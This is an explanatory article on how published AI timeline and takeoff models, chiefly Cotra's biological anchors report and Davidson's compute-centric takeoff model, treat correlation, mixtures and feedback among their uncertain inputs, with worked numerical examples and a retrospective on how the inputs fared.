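# How published AI timeline and takeoff models treat dependence between their inputs

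## What it means for a model's inputs to depend on each other

An AI timeline model is a calculation that estimates when AI systems will reach some level of ability, for instance when they could do all the programming work of a leading AI company. A takeoff model estimates how quickly AI would keep improving once AI systems do much of the research on AI. The main published models of both kinds date from 2020 onwards. They need numbers that nobody has measured directly, such as how much computation a given ability takes, or how much harder each research advance is than the one before. A quantity that a model needs but does not calculate is an *input*, or *parameter*.

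Because the inputs are so uncertain, forecasters usually give each one a probability distribution instead of a single value. They then use Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the resulting uncertainty in the answer. In each run, a computer draws one value for every input, does the calculation, and records the result. After several thousand runs, the forecaster reports the median result (half the results lie below it) and often the 80% interval, which stretches from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

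*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, uses this method. One input is the time it would take to make an AI programmer fast and cheap enough once it is good enough. Jurkovic put the median at 6 months and the 80% interval at 1 to 36 months. The distribution is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the delay follows a bell curve, so a delay of more than six times the median is as likely as one of less than a sixth of it. Lifland's version of the simpler of the paper's two models gave a median of 2027 and an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039.

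The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) separates variability, such as the real differences in body weight between people, from uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge. An AI forecast is nearly all uncertainty, because there will be only one arrival date and the distribution describes how strongly the forecaster believes in each possible date.

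### Independent sampling and what it does to the spread

Under *independent sampling*, the computer draws each input without regard to the values it has drawn for the others. This is the easy choice, and Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, complain that risk analysts often make it even when they know it to be false. A textbook formula gives the consequence for a sum of two inputs:

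$$\mathrm{Var}(X+Y)=\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2+2\rho\,\sigma_X\sigma_Y$$

Here σ is an input's standard deviation, its square is the variance, and ρ is the correlation between the two inputs, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the inputs are independent. For a difference, X − Y, the last term changes sign.

Whether ignoring dependence makes a forecast too narrow depends on how the inputs combine. Suppose a milestone has to wait for two delays, one after the other, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. If the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, their sum has a standard deviation of √18, or 4.2 years. If ρ = 0.7, it rises to 5.5 years. The difference between the delays also has a standard deviation of 4.2 years at ρ = 0, but at ρ = 0.7 it falls to 2.3 years. A forecaster who overlooks a positive correlation will therefore be too confident about the sum and not confident enough about the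 difference.

Many AI timeline and takeoff models multiply and divide their inputs, whereas this example adds and subtracts them. Taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition and division into subtraction, so positive correlation likewise widens the proportional spread of a product and narrows that of a ratio.

When inputs are skewed, the dependence between them can change the median of their sum as well as the width of its interval, even though the mean stays the same. For example, suppose a simulation adds two delays that both have Jurkovic's distribution. If it draws them independently, the total has a median of about 17 months and an 80% interval of roughly 4 to 68 months. If it ties them perfectly, so that both always land on the same percentile, the median is 12 months and the interval is 2 to 72. The independent median is higher because each run has two separate chances of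 a very long delay, and one is enough to make the total long. Tying the delays together brings the median date forward by five months without changing the forecaster's distribution for either delay.

### Correlated sampling

*Correlated sampling* means drawing inputs so that high values of one tend to come with high (or low) values of another. This is simple for bell curves and awkward for anything else, and the inputs of a single model may have several different shapes. The usual way round the problem is a *Gaussian copula*, which correlates the percentiles and leaves the shapes alone. For two inputs X and Y, each run goes as follows:

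1. Draw two independent numbers, Z₁ and W, from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1).
2. Compute Z₂ = ρZ₁ + √(1 − ρ²)·W. This number also follows a standard bell curve, and it has correlation ρ with Z₁.
3. Convert Z₁ and Z₂ to percentiles.
4. Take the value of X at the first percentile of X's own distribution, and the value of Y at the second percentile of Y's.

Suppose ρ = 0.7 and the computer draws Z₁ = 1 and W = −0.5. Then Z₂ = 0.34, so Z₁ is at the 84th percentile and Z₂ at the 63rd. If X is Jurkovic's delay, it is about 24 months in this run. If Y is a delay with a median of 3 months and an 80% interval of 0.5 to 18, it is just under 5 months. Independent sampling would have used W directly, which is at the 31st percentile, and Y would have been 1.5 months. The correlation with the long first delay therefore made the second delay longer. Lifland and Jurkovic use this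 method, with ρ = 0.7, to correlate one group of their inputs.

The 0.7 is the correlation between the bell-curve draws in step 2, not between the delays themselves. As the statistics-software company SAS (2021) explains, the later steps preserve the order of the draws and therefore their rank correlation, which here is 0.68. The ordinary correlation between the two delays in months is about 0.48, because a few very large values dominate it. Using 0.7 in the variance formula for these delays would therefore overstate the effect.

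A deeper limitation is that many different patterns of dependence can have the same correlation. Ferson and colleagues took two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and arranged them in ten patterns that all had a correlation of zero. The chance of a sum below 14 ranged from zero to almost 30%. Using a Gaussian copula means assuming one particular pattern, and the choice matters most in the tails, where the very early and very late dates are. EPA advises analysts who suspect a dependence but lack data to try a range of assumptions and report the results. That is sensible, but Ferson and colleagues point out that changing just the correlation coefficient covers only a small part of the range of possible dependence.

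### Shared variables and mixtures

A second way to make inputs depend on each other is to use a *shared variable*, an uncertain quantity that the computer draws once per run and uses in several parts of the model. For example, if growth in chip spending affects both how large AI systems become and how many experiments researchers can afford, the model can use the same draw of spending growth to calculate both. Each part may also have an independent error term for whatever spending does not explain.

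Modelling a common factor explicitly can produce the same statistics as a copula. Two normally distributed inputs have a correlation of 0.7 if a common factor accounts for 70% of the variance of each. Readers can identify and dispute the common factor, whereas they have to take a bare correlation largely on trust. Some methodologists want analysts to treat all dependence this way. Ferson and colleagues think that is unworkable as a general rule, because every common cause has causes of its own and the modelling never ends. A more pressing problem for AI forecasts is that the forecaster may strongly suspect a common factor but be unable to name it.

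A *mixture* is a forecast that gives weights to rival hypotheses or methods. Lifland, for example, gave 45% to steady exponential growth in the length of the tasks AI can do, 45% to faster than exponential growth and 10% to slower. Each run of a simulation picks a hypothesis at random according to the weights and then assumes it is true. A hypothesis that sets only one input leaves the others unaffected, but one that sets several (for example, that AI needs little computation and research stays easy) acts as a shared variable. Those inputs then become correlated across the runs, even if the simulation draws them independently within each hypothesis.

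### Feedback, and the difference between belief and cause

*Feedback* occurs when a model's output at one moment changes its inputs at the next. The central feedback in this subject is that better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI.

For example, suppose two stages of research lie ahead, each of which would take 12 months at today's pace. As the work advances, AI help raises the pace by a constant percentage per unit of progress, until it reaches four times today's at the end of the second stage. The stages then take 8.7 and 4.3 months. If the final pace is instead sixteen times today's, they take 6.5 and 1.6 months. Both calculations include feedback from progress to pace, but neither involves probability, because each is a single run with fixed inputs.

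Dependence can mean either that a forecaster's beliefs about one input depend on their beliefs about another, or that there is a causal link inside the simulated world. Discussions of AI models often confuse the two.

Two inputs can be dependent even if neither influences the other, because learning the true value of one may change what the forecaster believes about the other. Nuclear safety engineers, for example, use the same data to estimate the failure rates of many identical components, such as valves. One valve's failure rate doesn't affect another's, but if the data are misleading, all the estimates will be wrong together, so an analyst who learns that one is too low should raise the others. Choi (2017) discusses this as *state-of-knowledge correlation* (SOKC) in *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification*. Lifland and Jurkovic correlate their inputs for this kind of reason.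 They think the difficulties of the various capabilities AI still lacks are probably correlated, so a forecaster who has underestimated one may well have underestimated them all.

The two research stages can illustrate the reverse case. Suppose the forecaster is uncertain about the size of each stage and about the final pace, sees no connection among the three, and has the computer draw them independently. The *durations* of the stages still tend to rise and fall together across the runs, because a high final pace shortens both.

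Adding one kind of dependence therefore does not make up for leaving out the other. A model with elaborate feedbacks can still produce too narrow an interval if its author drew a dozen inputs independently when the same mistake could affect them all. Correlating the inputs, however strongly, does not make simulated AI speed up simulated research. Including both kinds can also count the same effect twice. If the forecaster expects fast early progress to go with fast later progress *only* because AI will be helping, and the model already includes that help, adding a correlation exaggerates the effect.

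### Effective compute and the returns to research

In takeoff models, the feedback usually works through software. Developers can make a system more capable by training it with more compute or by finding algorithms that do more with the same compute. *Effective compute* combines the two by multiplying training compute by software efficiency. For example, ten times the training compute with software three times as efficient gives thirty times the effective compute.

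Software efficiency, S, grows because people (or AI systems) do research on it. Several models describe this with a law borrowed from the economics of growth:

$$\frac{dS/dt}{S}\;\propto\;(\text{research input})^{\lambda}\,S^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of efficiency. The exponent λ measures the returns to doing more research at once. It is usually below 1 because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder further improvements become as software gets better. Their ratio, r = λ/β, is the *returns to software research*.

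Rearranging the law shows what r measures. S to the power β is proportional to the running total of (research input)^λ. If research input grows at a steady rate g, that total soon grows at a rate of λg, so S grows at λg/β, while cumulative research input grows at g. Each time cumulative research input doubles, software efficiency therefore doubles r times. In his own May 2025 update to the forecast, Lifland adopted a simple version of this idea, in which every doubling of total research effort yields the same amount of progress. He noted that Tom Davidson's earlier takeoff model uses the same assumption.

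Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that research input is proportional to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β). Growth accelerates if r is above 1, with each improvement bringing the next one sooner, and slows if r is below 1, even though AI is still improving itself. The results of the 2025 simulations of a software intelligence explosion depend largely on the estimates of r.

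Even when the equation includes the feedback, the result depends on how a forecaster's beliefs about λ and β are related. As the rearranged law shows, we can estimate only the ratio r = λ/β from data on steady growth in research input and efficiency, so a high λ with a high β fits the data as well as a low λ with a low β. A forecaster who relies on such data should therefore expect the two exponents to be high together or low together. Suppose each has an 80% interval running from about two-thirds of its median to one and a half times it, and the median of r is 1.2. Drawing λ and β independently gives r above 1 in 66% of runs, while correlating their logarithms at 0.7 raises this to 77%.

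## 2020 to 2022: Timeline reports anchored on the compute of the brain

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the biological anchors report, or Bio Anchors. Several later models built on its forecast. Cotra asked when an AI developer could first afford to train a *transformative model*, one whose copies, running in large numbers, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She measured computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The numbers are so large that they are easier to count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

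The calculation has two halves. Cotra first estimated how much compute the training would take with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how much compute a developer could buy in each later year, and how much further better algorithms would make it go. Training becomes affordable in the first year Y for which

$$\log R_{2020}\;\le\;\log(\text{dollars}_Y)+\log(\text{FLOP per dollar}_Y)+\log(\text{algorithmic gain}_Y)$$

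Cotra gave the requirement, R, a probability distribution. The terms on the right are fixed curves, so the chance that training is affordable by year Y is the share of R's distribution that lies below their total for that year. Open Philanthropy's public files are divided the same way, with a Python notebook for the compute requirement and a separate spreadsheet for the dates.

### The compute requirement

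Cotra treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much compute it took to "train" one. Because that question has no single answer, she set up six hypotheses and gave each a weight, which makes the requirement a mixture. The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) and the weights from Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022). (Epoch AI has the short-horizon and long-horizon weights the other way round.)

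| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like neural network, with useful feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
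| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes much more than the anchors suggest | – | 10% |

For the three neural network hypotheses, the estimate goes like this (using medians):

1. The brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.
2. A transformative model built with 2020 methods needs ten times as much, 10¹⁶, for each *subjective second*, the time it takes to process what a person takes in during one second.
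3. At the proportions usual in neural networks, a model of that power has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
4. The number of data points needed grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³.
5. Each data point takes H subjective seconds. H is the *effective horizon*, roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

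Multiplying these medians gives 10²⁹ × H, although Cotra's full distributions centre on about 10³⁰ × H. Cotra assigns distributions to brain compute, model size and the scaling law. H is log-uniform within each hypothesis, so it is as likely to lie between 1 and 10 seconds as between 10 and 100 seconds.

Two quantities in the chain depend on the model's processing power. A more powerful model uses more compute on each data point, and it also has more parameters and so needs more data. Total training compute therefore scales with processing power raised to the 1.8. If the standard deviation of processing power is one order of magnitude, the standard deviation of total training compute is 1.8 orders of magnitude. Drawing the compute per data point and the number of data points independently, with the same spreads, would give only 1.3.

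The estimate of the brain's processing power also enters five of the six hypotheses, which together carry 80% of the weight. Evolution is the exception, because Cotra calculated it from the nervous system of a nematode worm, multiplied by the number of creatures alive at any time. Each run of the mixture uses only one hypothesis, so the overall distribution is the same whether or not the hypotheses tend to be wrong together. But revising the estimate changes all five at once. If the brain turned out to do a tenth of the computation Cotra thought, the neural network hypotheses would need about 63 times less compute, and the lifetime and genome hypotheses ten times less.

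Cotra set the width of the distribution partly by working backwards from a total. In discussion of the draft, she explained that she had aimed for about five orders of magnitude either way, on top of the uncertainty about the anchor, and had then divided this between model size and the scaling law. One advantage of this method is that if she had thought the two errors were correlated, she could have made each distribution narrower and kept the same total.

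An error shared by all the hypotheses is harder to allow for. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* explains that they all assume running the model takes nearly all the compute used in training, and running its simulated environment takes very little. If that assumption is wrong, every estimate in the table is too low. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" roughly allows for a shared error, but only one that makes the estimates too low.

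### The projections

Cotra expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling by about six orders of magnitude, and better algorithms to halve the compute requirement every two to three years. Together, the three trends multiply effective compute by about 2.5 a year until they approach their limits.

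Cotra used the same curves for spending and hardware prices under every hypothesis, but set the ceiling on algorithmic progress separately for each, at between one and five orders of magnitude. She assumed that the harder the problem was with 2020 methods, the more room there was for improvement. This makes algorithmic progress depend on the compute requirement, which brings the dates closer together. The lifetime and evolution medians are 13 orders of magnitude apart in the table, but the gap eventually shrinks to nine if lifetime has the lowest ceiling and evolution the highest.

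A pessimist might instead expect that if AI is harder than it looks, good algorithms will also be slow to arrive. That link would push the late dates later. Within each hypothesis, Cotra's fixed curves apply the same rate of algorithmic progress whether the sampled compute requirement is unusually high or low, so they can't represent this link.

The result was an 8% chance that training would be affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, with a median of 2052. Transformative AI could arrive before or after training became affordable, but Cotra guessed that the reasons to expect each roughly cancelled out, and rounded the median to 2050. Her sensitivity analysis also produced an aggressive median of 2040 and a conservative one of 2080. These scenarios show how far the median might move, but they do not widen the original distribution.

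### What the fixed curves leave out

The main complaint in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) is that all the projections are "just point estimates", so the final dates don't reflect uncertainty about them. A simple example shows the rough size of the effect. If we ignore the ceilings, effective compute takes about 31 years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude at Cotra's rates. Suppose that each of the three growth rates, measured in orders of magnitude a year, has a standard deviation of 30% of its value (a figure chosen only for illustration). If the three are independent, a combined rate one standard deviation above or below the middle gives 26 or 37 years. If they have a correlation of 0.7, it gives 24 or 42 years.

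That change is noticeable but not overwhelming, since Cotra's dates already ran from 2031 at the 10th percentile to beyond 2100 at the 90th. The commenter thought the corrected distribution would be wider and later, partly because hardware prices had recently been falling more slowly than Cotra assumed. A reader replied that greater uncertainty should also raise the chance of AI by 2030, because it adds probability to the early tail as well as the late one. These claims are compatible, because the median can move later while the chance of a very early date rises.

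Two of the points raised in that exchange imply a correlation, though nobody proposed one. The commenter suggested that anyone who expects slower hardware progress should be similarly conservative about things that depend on it, which might include algorithms. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, which need chips. If algorithmic progress does depend on hardware in this way, slow hardware progress delays AI both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

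Another reader linked hardware prices to spending. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. On those trends, a single year's factories would cost all of world GDP by about 2080, so the growth in their cost has to slow well before then. If chips have kept getting cheaper because factories have grown more expensive, the amount of computation a dollar buys might go from doubling every 3.5 years to doubling every twenty or so. Someone objected that each factory's output had risen along with its cost, and the reader replied that smaller, cheaper factories would be too inefficient to solve the problem. The details are disputable, but Cotra's model can't represent the argument, because its price curve doesn't depend on how much anyone invests.

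### Roodman's objection to averaging the hypotheses

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of the report in April 2020, objected to the mixture itself. In principle, he argued, the hypotheses all measure the same thing, namely the compute a transformative model needs. If they are several uncertain measurements of one quantity, then Bayesian reasoning requires the forecaster to multiply the distributions together at each point and rescale the result, whereas Cotra took a weighted average of them. For two bell curves with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, multiplying gives another bell curve, with the mean

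$$\mu=\frac{\mu_1/\sigma_1^2+\mu_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2}$$

Suppose only the lifetime and evolution hypotheses are combined, with medians of 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude each. Averaging them with equal weights gives two separate humps and an overall standard deviation of 6.8 orders of magnitude. Multiplying them gives a single hump around 10³⁴·⁵ with a standard deviation of 1.4 orders of magnitude, in a region that is very unlikely under both hypotheses. Roodman acknowledged that this is weird. The intuition is that if both are measurements of the same quantity, the middle is the least unlikely place for its true value.

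He thought Cotra should look for the least implausible way to reconcile the frameworks rather than apply the formula mechanically, and he favoured a single framework with two levels of training. At the lower level, training sets the parameters of one neural network, much as an organism learns while it grows up. At the upper level, AI researchers explore different designs, as evolution did with brains. A whole run of lower-level training, with its huge number of small updates, counts as one step at the upper level. This makes lifetime learning and evolution two parts of the same process rather than alternatives, so a forecaster would have to estimate both how many designs researchers need to try and how much compute each trial takes.

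Readers of the review defended the averaging. One replied that Cotra's weights are probabilities that the first achievable transformative AI will be of a given kind. It can't be both a short-horizon and a long-horizon network, the reader argued, so multiplying the two distributions is meaningless. Multiplication would be correct if the anchors were different sources of information about the same fact, but in this reader's view they aren't. Another reader thought the approach amounted to Bayesian model averaging, a standard way of handling rival models.

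The reply seems right about what the weights mean. The formula for multiplying also treats the measurements as having independent errors, but five of Cotra's hypotheses rest on the same estimate of the brain's compute. Multiplying them would count that estimate five times and produce a distribution that is far too narrow. Neither point affects Roodman's two-level framework, which doesn't need the formula.

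Another suggestion from the same discussion was to treat the hypotheses as separate routes to AI and take the earliest date. Dependence between the routes would then strongly affect the forecast. If two routes each have a 50% chance of succeeding by 2050, the chance that at least one does is 75% if they are independent and 50% if they always succeed or fail together. Cotra avoided this problem by making each weight the probability that a given route is the cheapest, but the forecaster must then estimate the dependence informally.

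Eliezer Yudkowsky, another critic of the report, made a version of this argument in which the routes depend on each other, as Scott Alexander recounts in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Yudkowsky reasoned that if existing methods were going to pay off only in the 2050s, people would work hard on new ones and would probably find one sooner. A high compute requirement for deep learning is therefore a reason to expect some other route to succeed first, which lowers the probability of late dates.

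### Cotra's 2022 revision

In August 2022, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* moved her own median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040 and raised her probability of it by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance. The first was that she now thought a model that could automate most AI research would be enough, whereas she had previously imagined one that could do nearly all remote work, especially scientific research. Such a model could be smaller and could learn from shorter tasks, so this one change lowered both the model size and the horizon. A forecaster who sampled those two inputs independently would have missed this possibility.

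The fourth item on Cotra's list was "endogeneities in spending and research progress". A quantity is endogenous if the model calculates it instead of taking it as an input. Her projections had been simple trendlines, and she now wanted a model in which research progress depends on research investment. In such a model, profitable AI products would attract more investment and speed up progress in both hardware and software, and AI systems would take over part of the research before they were transformative. She credited Carl Shulman with raising the point and Tom Davidson with researching it. The update has no equations for these effects. Davidson's model, published the following year, supplied equations and reused her compute requirement.

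The new dates, which Cotra estimated without a spreadsheet, reflected the same thinking about spending. Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040 and 60% by 2050. A reader pointed out that this means the probability rises by 3.75 percentage points a year from 2036 to 2040 and then by only one a year. Cotra defended the general shape, arguing that spending on large models was rising fast because it had started low, and that the boom could not last unless it produced transformative AI, so the chance per year should fall once spending slowed. The reader agreed about the slowdown but thought that one would have to be very sure it came in about 2040 to justify such a sudden drop. As with the earlier objection to fixed curves, the reader's point was that averaging over different dates for the slowdown would give a smoother curve.

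Discussion of the update also revealed a dependence within the compute requirement, between parameters and training data. New research on language models, known as the Chinchilla result, had found that training uses compute most efficiently when data grows in proportion to a model's parameters, rather than as their 0.8 power. Cotra had fixed the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so for her the finding meant more data and later dates. Some readers found this backwards, since researchers had just learned to train models with less compute. One of them explained that the direction depends on what the forecaster holds constant. The finding raises the compute requirement if the model's size is fixed, but lowers it if performance is fixed, because a smaller model trained on more data can do as well. Parameters and data are therefore partly substitutes, and a forecast that fixes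 parameters by analogy with the brain doesn't allow for that substitution.

Hobbhahn changed the inputs to the original model. In his best guess, algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 1.3 to 1.6 years, a transformative model needs about a third of the brain's processing power (Cotra had ten times as much), and the genome and evolution hypotheses lose most of their weight. The median moves from about 2052 to 2036. His only change in the other direction was a slower fall in hardware prices, which he later decided was probably a mistake. Hobbhahn stresses that he did not look for reasons to expect AI sooner. Still, it is hard to regard the revisions as independent pieces of evidence, because one person made them all and nearly all point the same way.

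He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times of hardware and algorithms, when it should have used distributions that change over time. He kept the single values in his version of the model and tried to account for the missing uncertainty by widening his personal forecast, without a formula for how much to widen it. His personal forecast has a median of 2041, with 30 years between the 10th and 75th percentiles, compared with 27 in his version of the model. He also noted that the report did not model how better AI speeds up algorithmic progress, which he considered a crucial omission.

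### How the inputs had fared by 2026

Alexander's retrospective compares the projections with figures that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and from AI companies' plans for the next few years. In those figures, effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra and Davidson had expected 3.6-fold growth, according to Alexander. Their estimates of spending and hardware prices were close, but they ignored the possibility that developers would run training for longer. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at about 30% a year and which turned out to be about 200%.

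On these figures, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in logarithms. The share is closer to 60% if the starting point is the 2.5-fold annual growth implied by Cotra's long-run rates. Small differences in these rates have large effects on the date. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 30 years at 2.5-fold a year, 22 years at 3.6-fold and just under 12 years at 10.7-fold. Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 when Crox entered the new rates.

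The compute requirement held up better, although critics had mocked it most. The AI 2027 team has guessed that AI needs a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months before it can start to seriously improve itself. If that is right, Alexander notes, all three of Cotra's horizons were off by at least a factor of ten. But the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, and keeping only a brain-like network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. Cotra averaged the anchors, so their errors could cancel, but she multiplied the growth rates together year after year, so errors in the same direction compounded.

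Alexander notes that Cotra's errors in the growth rates all had the same direction, but this doesn't show that she should have correlated the rates. The investment boom is an obvious common cause, since it paid for more chips, longer training runs and more research on algorithms, but Alexander explains the largest error, about algorithmic progress, differently. Cotra relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate, because researchers can aim directly at a simple benchmark but not at a transformative model. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching the 2012 system was an easy task. On this account, she would have been wrong about algorithms even without the boom.

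One outcome cannot show which explanation is right, because three independent errors, each equally likely to be high or low, will all fall on the same side a quarter of the time. Measuring a correlation would take many forecasts of this kind, and so far there is only one history to compare them with.

Correlating the inputs would not have been enough to correct the forecast, because correlation makes the inputs more likely to all be wrong at once but does not widen the range of any one of them. In the earlier example, where each growth rate had a standard deviation of 30%, the actual algorithmic progress would be about ten standard deviations above the middle. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component. Alexander suggests that if she had given it a distribution, a formal sensitivity analysis might have identified it as one of the most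 important inputs.

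## 2023: Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built the kind of model she had asked for in 2022. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He calls this period takeoff. "Readily" means that firms would find it profitable to make the necessary adjustments and could do so within a year. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

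Davidson uses *AGI*, short for artificial general intelligence, to mean an AI system, or collection of systems, that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks. Automating these tasks also takes enough computing power to run AI in place of all the people who now do them, but in his simulations this requirement rarely delays automation. The research organisation Epoch AI wrote the code for his Full Takeoff Model and ran the simulations. Its paper *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can enter their own inputs.

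### The loop

Software efficiency (S), FLOP per dollar (H), and dollars spent (D) determine the effective compute (E) of the largest training run.

$$E=S\times H\times D,\qquad g_E=g_S+g_H+g_D$$

The second equation says that their growth rates add up. Cotra had projected the same quantities along fixed curves, whereas Davidson calculates them afresh at each time step:

1. The model multiplies S, H and D to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
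2. It converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can perform. At Davidson's best guess, 10³² FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.
3. It combines human labour, AI labour and capital to get the output of three sectors: goods and services, hardware research and software research.
4. It turns research into progress. Each doubling of cumulative research spending doubles H about five times and S about 1.25 times. In the notation introduced earlier, r is 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software.
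5. It updates GDP and the spending on training, and starts again.

*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the human workforce and general productivity follow paths set in advance, while capital, compute and automation depend on the previous step.

Investment in the model depends partly on AI progress. Davidson assumes that the world will "wake up" to the value of AI once AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Labour and capital in hardware research then grow at 17% a year instead of 4%, and labour in software research at 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. After that, spending on the largest run doubles about every three years, or faster if AI has accelerated GDP growth.

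### How AI and human labour combine across tasks

If AI can do half the tasks in a research project, the project's speed can more than double, because people can move to the other half and AI can do far more of its own half than people did. Economists model this with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. In the version Jones and Tonetti use in their work on automation, capital and labour can fully replace each other within a task, but a surplus of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

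In the simplest version, with AI in place of capital, L is human labour, A is AI labour and x is the share of tasks that AI has automated. People divide their time equally among the remaining tasks, and AI does the same among the automated ones. Output is then

$$Y=\left[x\left(\frac{A}{x}\right)^{\rho}+(1-x)\left(\frac{L}{1-x}\right)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter ρ sets how easily tasks substitute for each other (it is not a correlation here). When ρ is negative, the scarcest work limits what the rest can contribute, and lower values tighten this bottleneck. Davidson's best guess is −0.5.

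His limits on the effect of automation follow from this formula. If AI only matches human output per task, total output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x), because people are concentrating on fewer tasks. If AI labour is unlimited, the factor is

$$\frac{1}{(1-x)^{\,1-1/\rho}}$$

With ρ = −0.5, the exponent is 3. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating 20% multiplies it by between 1.25 and 1.95.

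The full model adds tasks that neither people nor AI can do because they need machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would raise GDP about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, chips for running experiments take the place of capital, so a shortage of compute can slow algorithmic progress.

### One turn of the loop in numbers

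Suppose the largest training run has just reached 10³² effective FLOP, so AI can automate 20% of research tasks and 20% of tasks elsewhere. Suppose too that AI does five times as much work on each automated task as people do on each remaining task (an illustrative figure). The formula then gives 1.58 times the research output of people alone.

Davidson's figures for human investment imply that software efficiency grows at about 31% a year, FLOP per dollar at about 25% and spending at about 22%. These rates are continuously compounded and assume that the largest training run already has its full share of the world's chips. AI labour multiplies the first two rates by 1.58, to 49% and 40%, because they depend on research. This raises the growth rate of effective compute from 78% to 111% a year, enough to triple it in a year rather than increase it 2.2-fold.

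The model's code spreads the intermediate levels of automation over the range by formula, and puts 50% automation at about 10³³·⁷ FLOP. On that scale, tripling effective compute raises the automated share from 20% to about 28%. If AI still does five times as much per task, research now runs at 1.97 times the human-only rate, and the next year starts faster than the last. (The example leaves out capital, the effect of higher GDP and the penalty for adding many researchers at once.)

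In Davidson's best-guess scenario, takeoff lasts about 12 years if only human investment drives progress and about 5 years once AI does part of the work. He explains this ratio with a toy model. Let u be the share of tasks still left to people. Without AI help, u falls at a constant rate of 1, so going from 0.8 to 0 takes 0.8 units of time. With help, it falls at a rate of 1/u, and the time is

$$\int_0^{0.8}u\,du=0.32$$

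That is 2.5 times faster, the same as in the simulations.

### The training requirement and the gap

The two most important inputs are the effective compute needed to train AGI and the *effective FLOP gap*, the ratio between that requirement and the compute needed for AI that can perform only 20% of tasks. Davidson's best guess for the gap is four orders of magnitude, but he finds anything from one to eight plausible because the evidence is imprecise. Comparisons of brain size and ability in people and animals suggest about two orders of magnitude, while the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about five. The gap is more than five orders of magnitude if AI can do 20% of tasks after training on short tasks but needs to train on long ones to do the rest.

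Both inputs affect both the date of AGI and the length of takeoff. A higher training requirement makes AGI later and takeoff slower. A larger gap also makes takeoff slower, but with the requirement held fixed it makes AGI *earlier*, because useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to speed up research. Davidson compared three combinations with the dates from Cotra's model:

| Compute to train AGI (FLOP) | Gap | Cotra's model | Davidson's model |
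|---|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 10³ | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁴ | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 10⁶ | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson's dates span 12 years, compared with 19 for Cotra's. One reason is that the training requirement for full automation rises by six orders of magnitude down the table, while the requirement for 20% automation rises by only three, from 10³⁰ to 10³³. The gap between the two is therefore wider in the harder cases, and AI starts helping at a much earlier stage.

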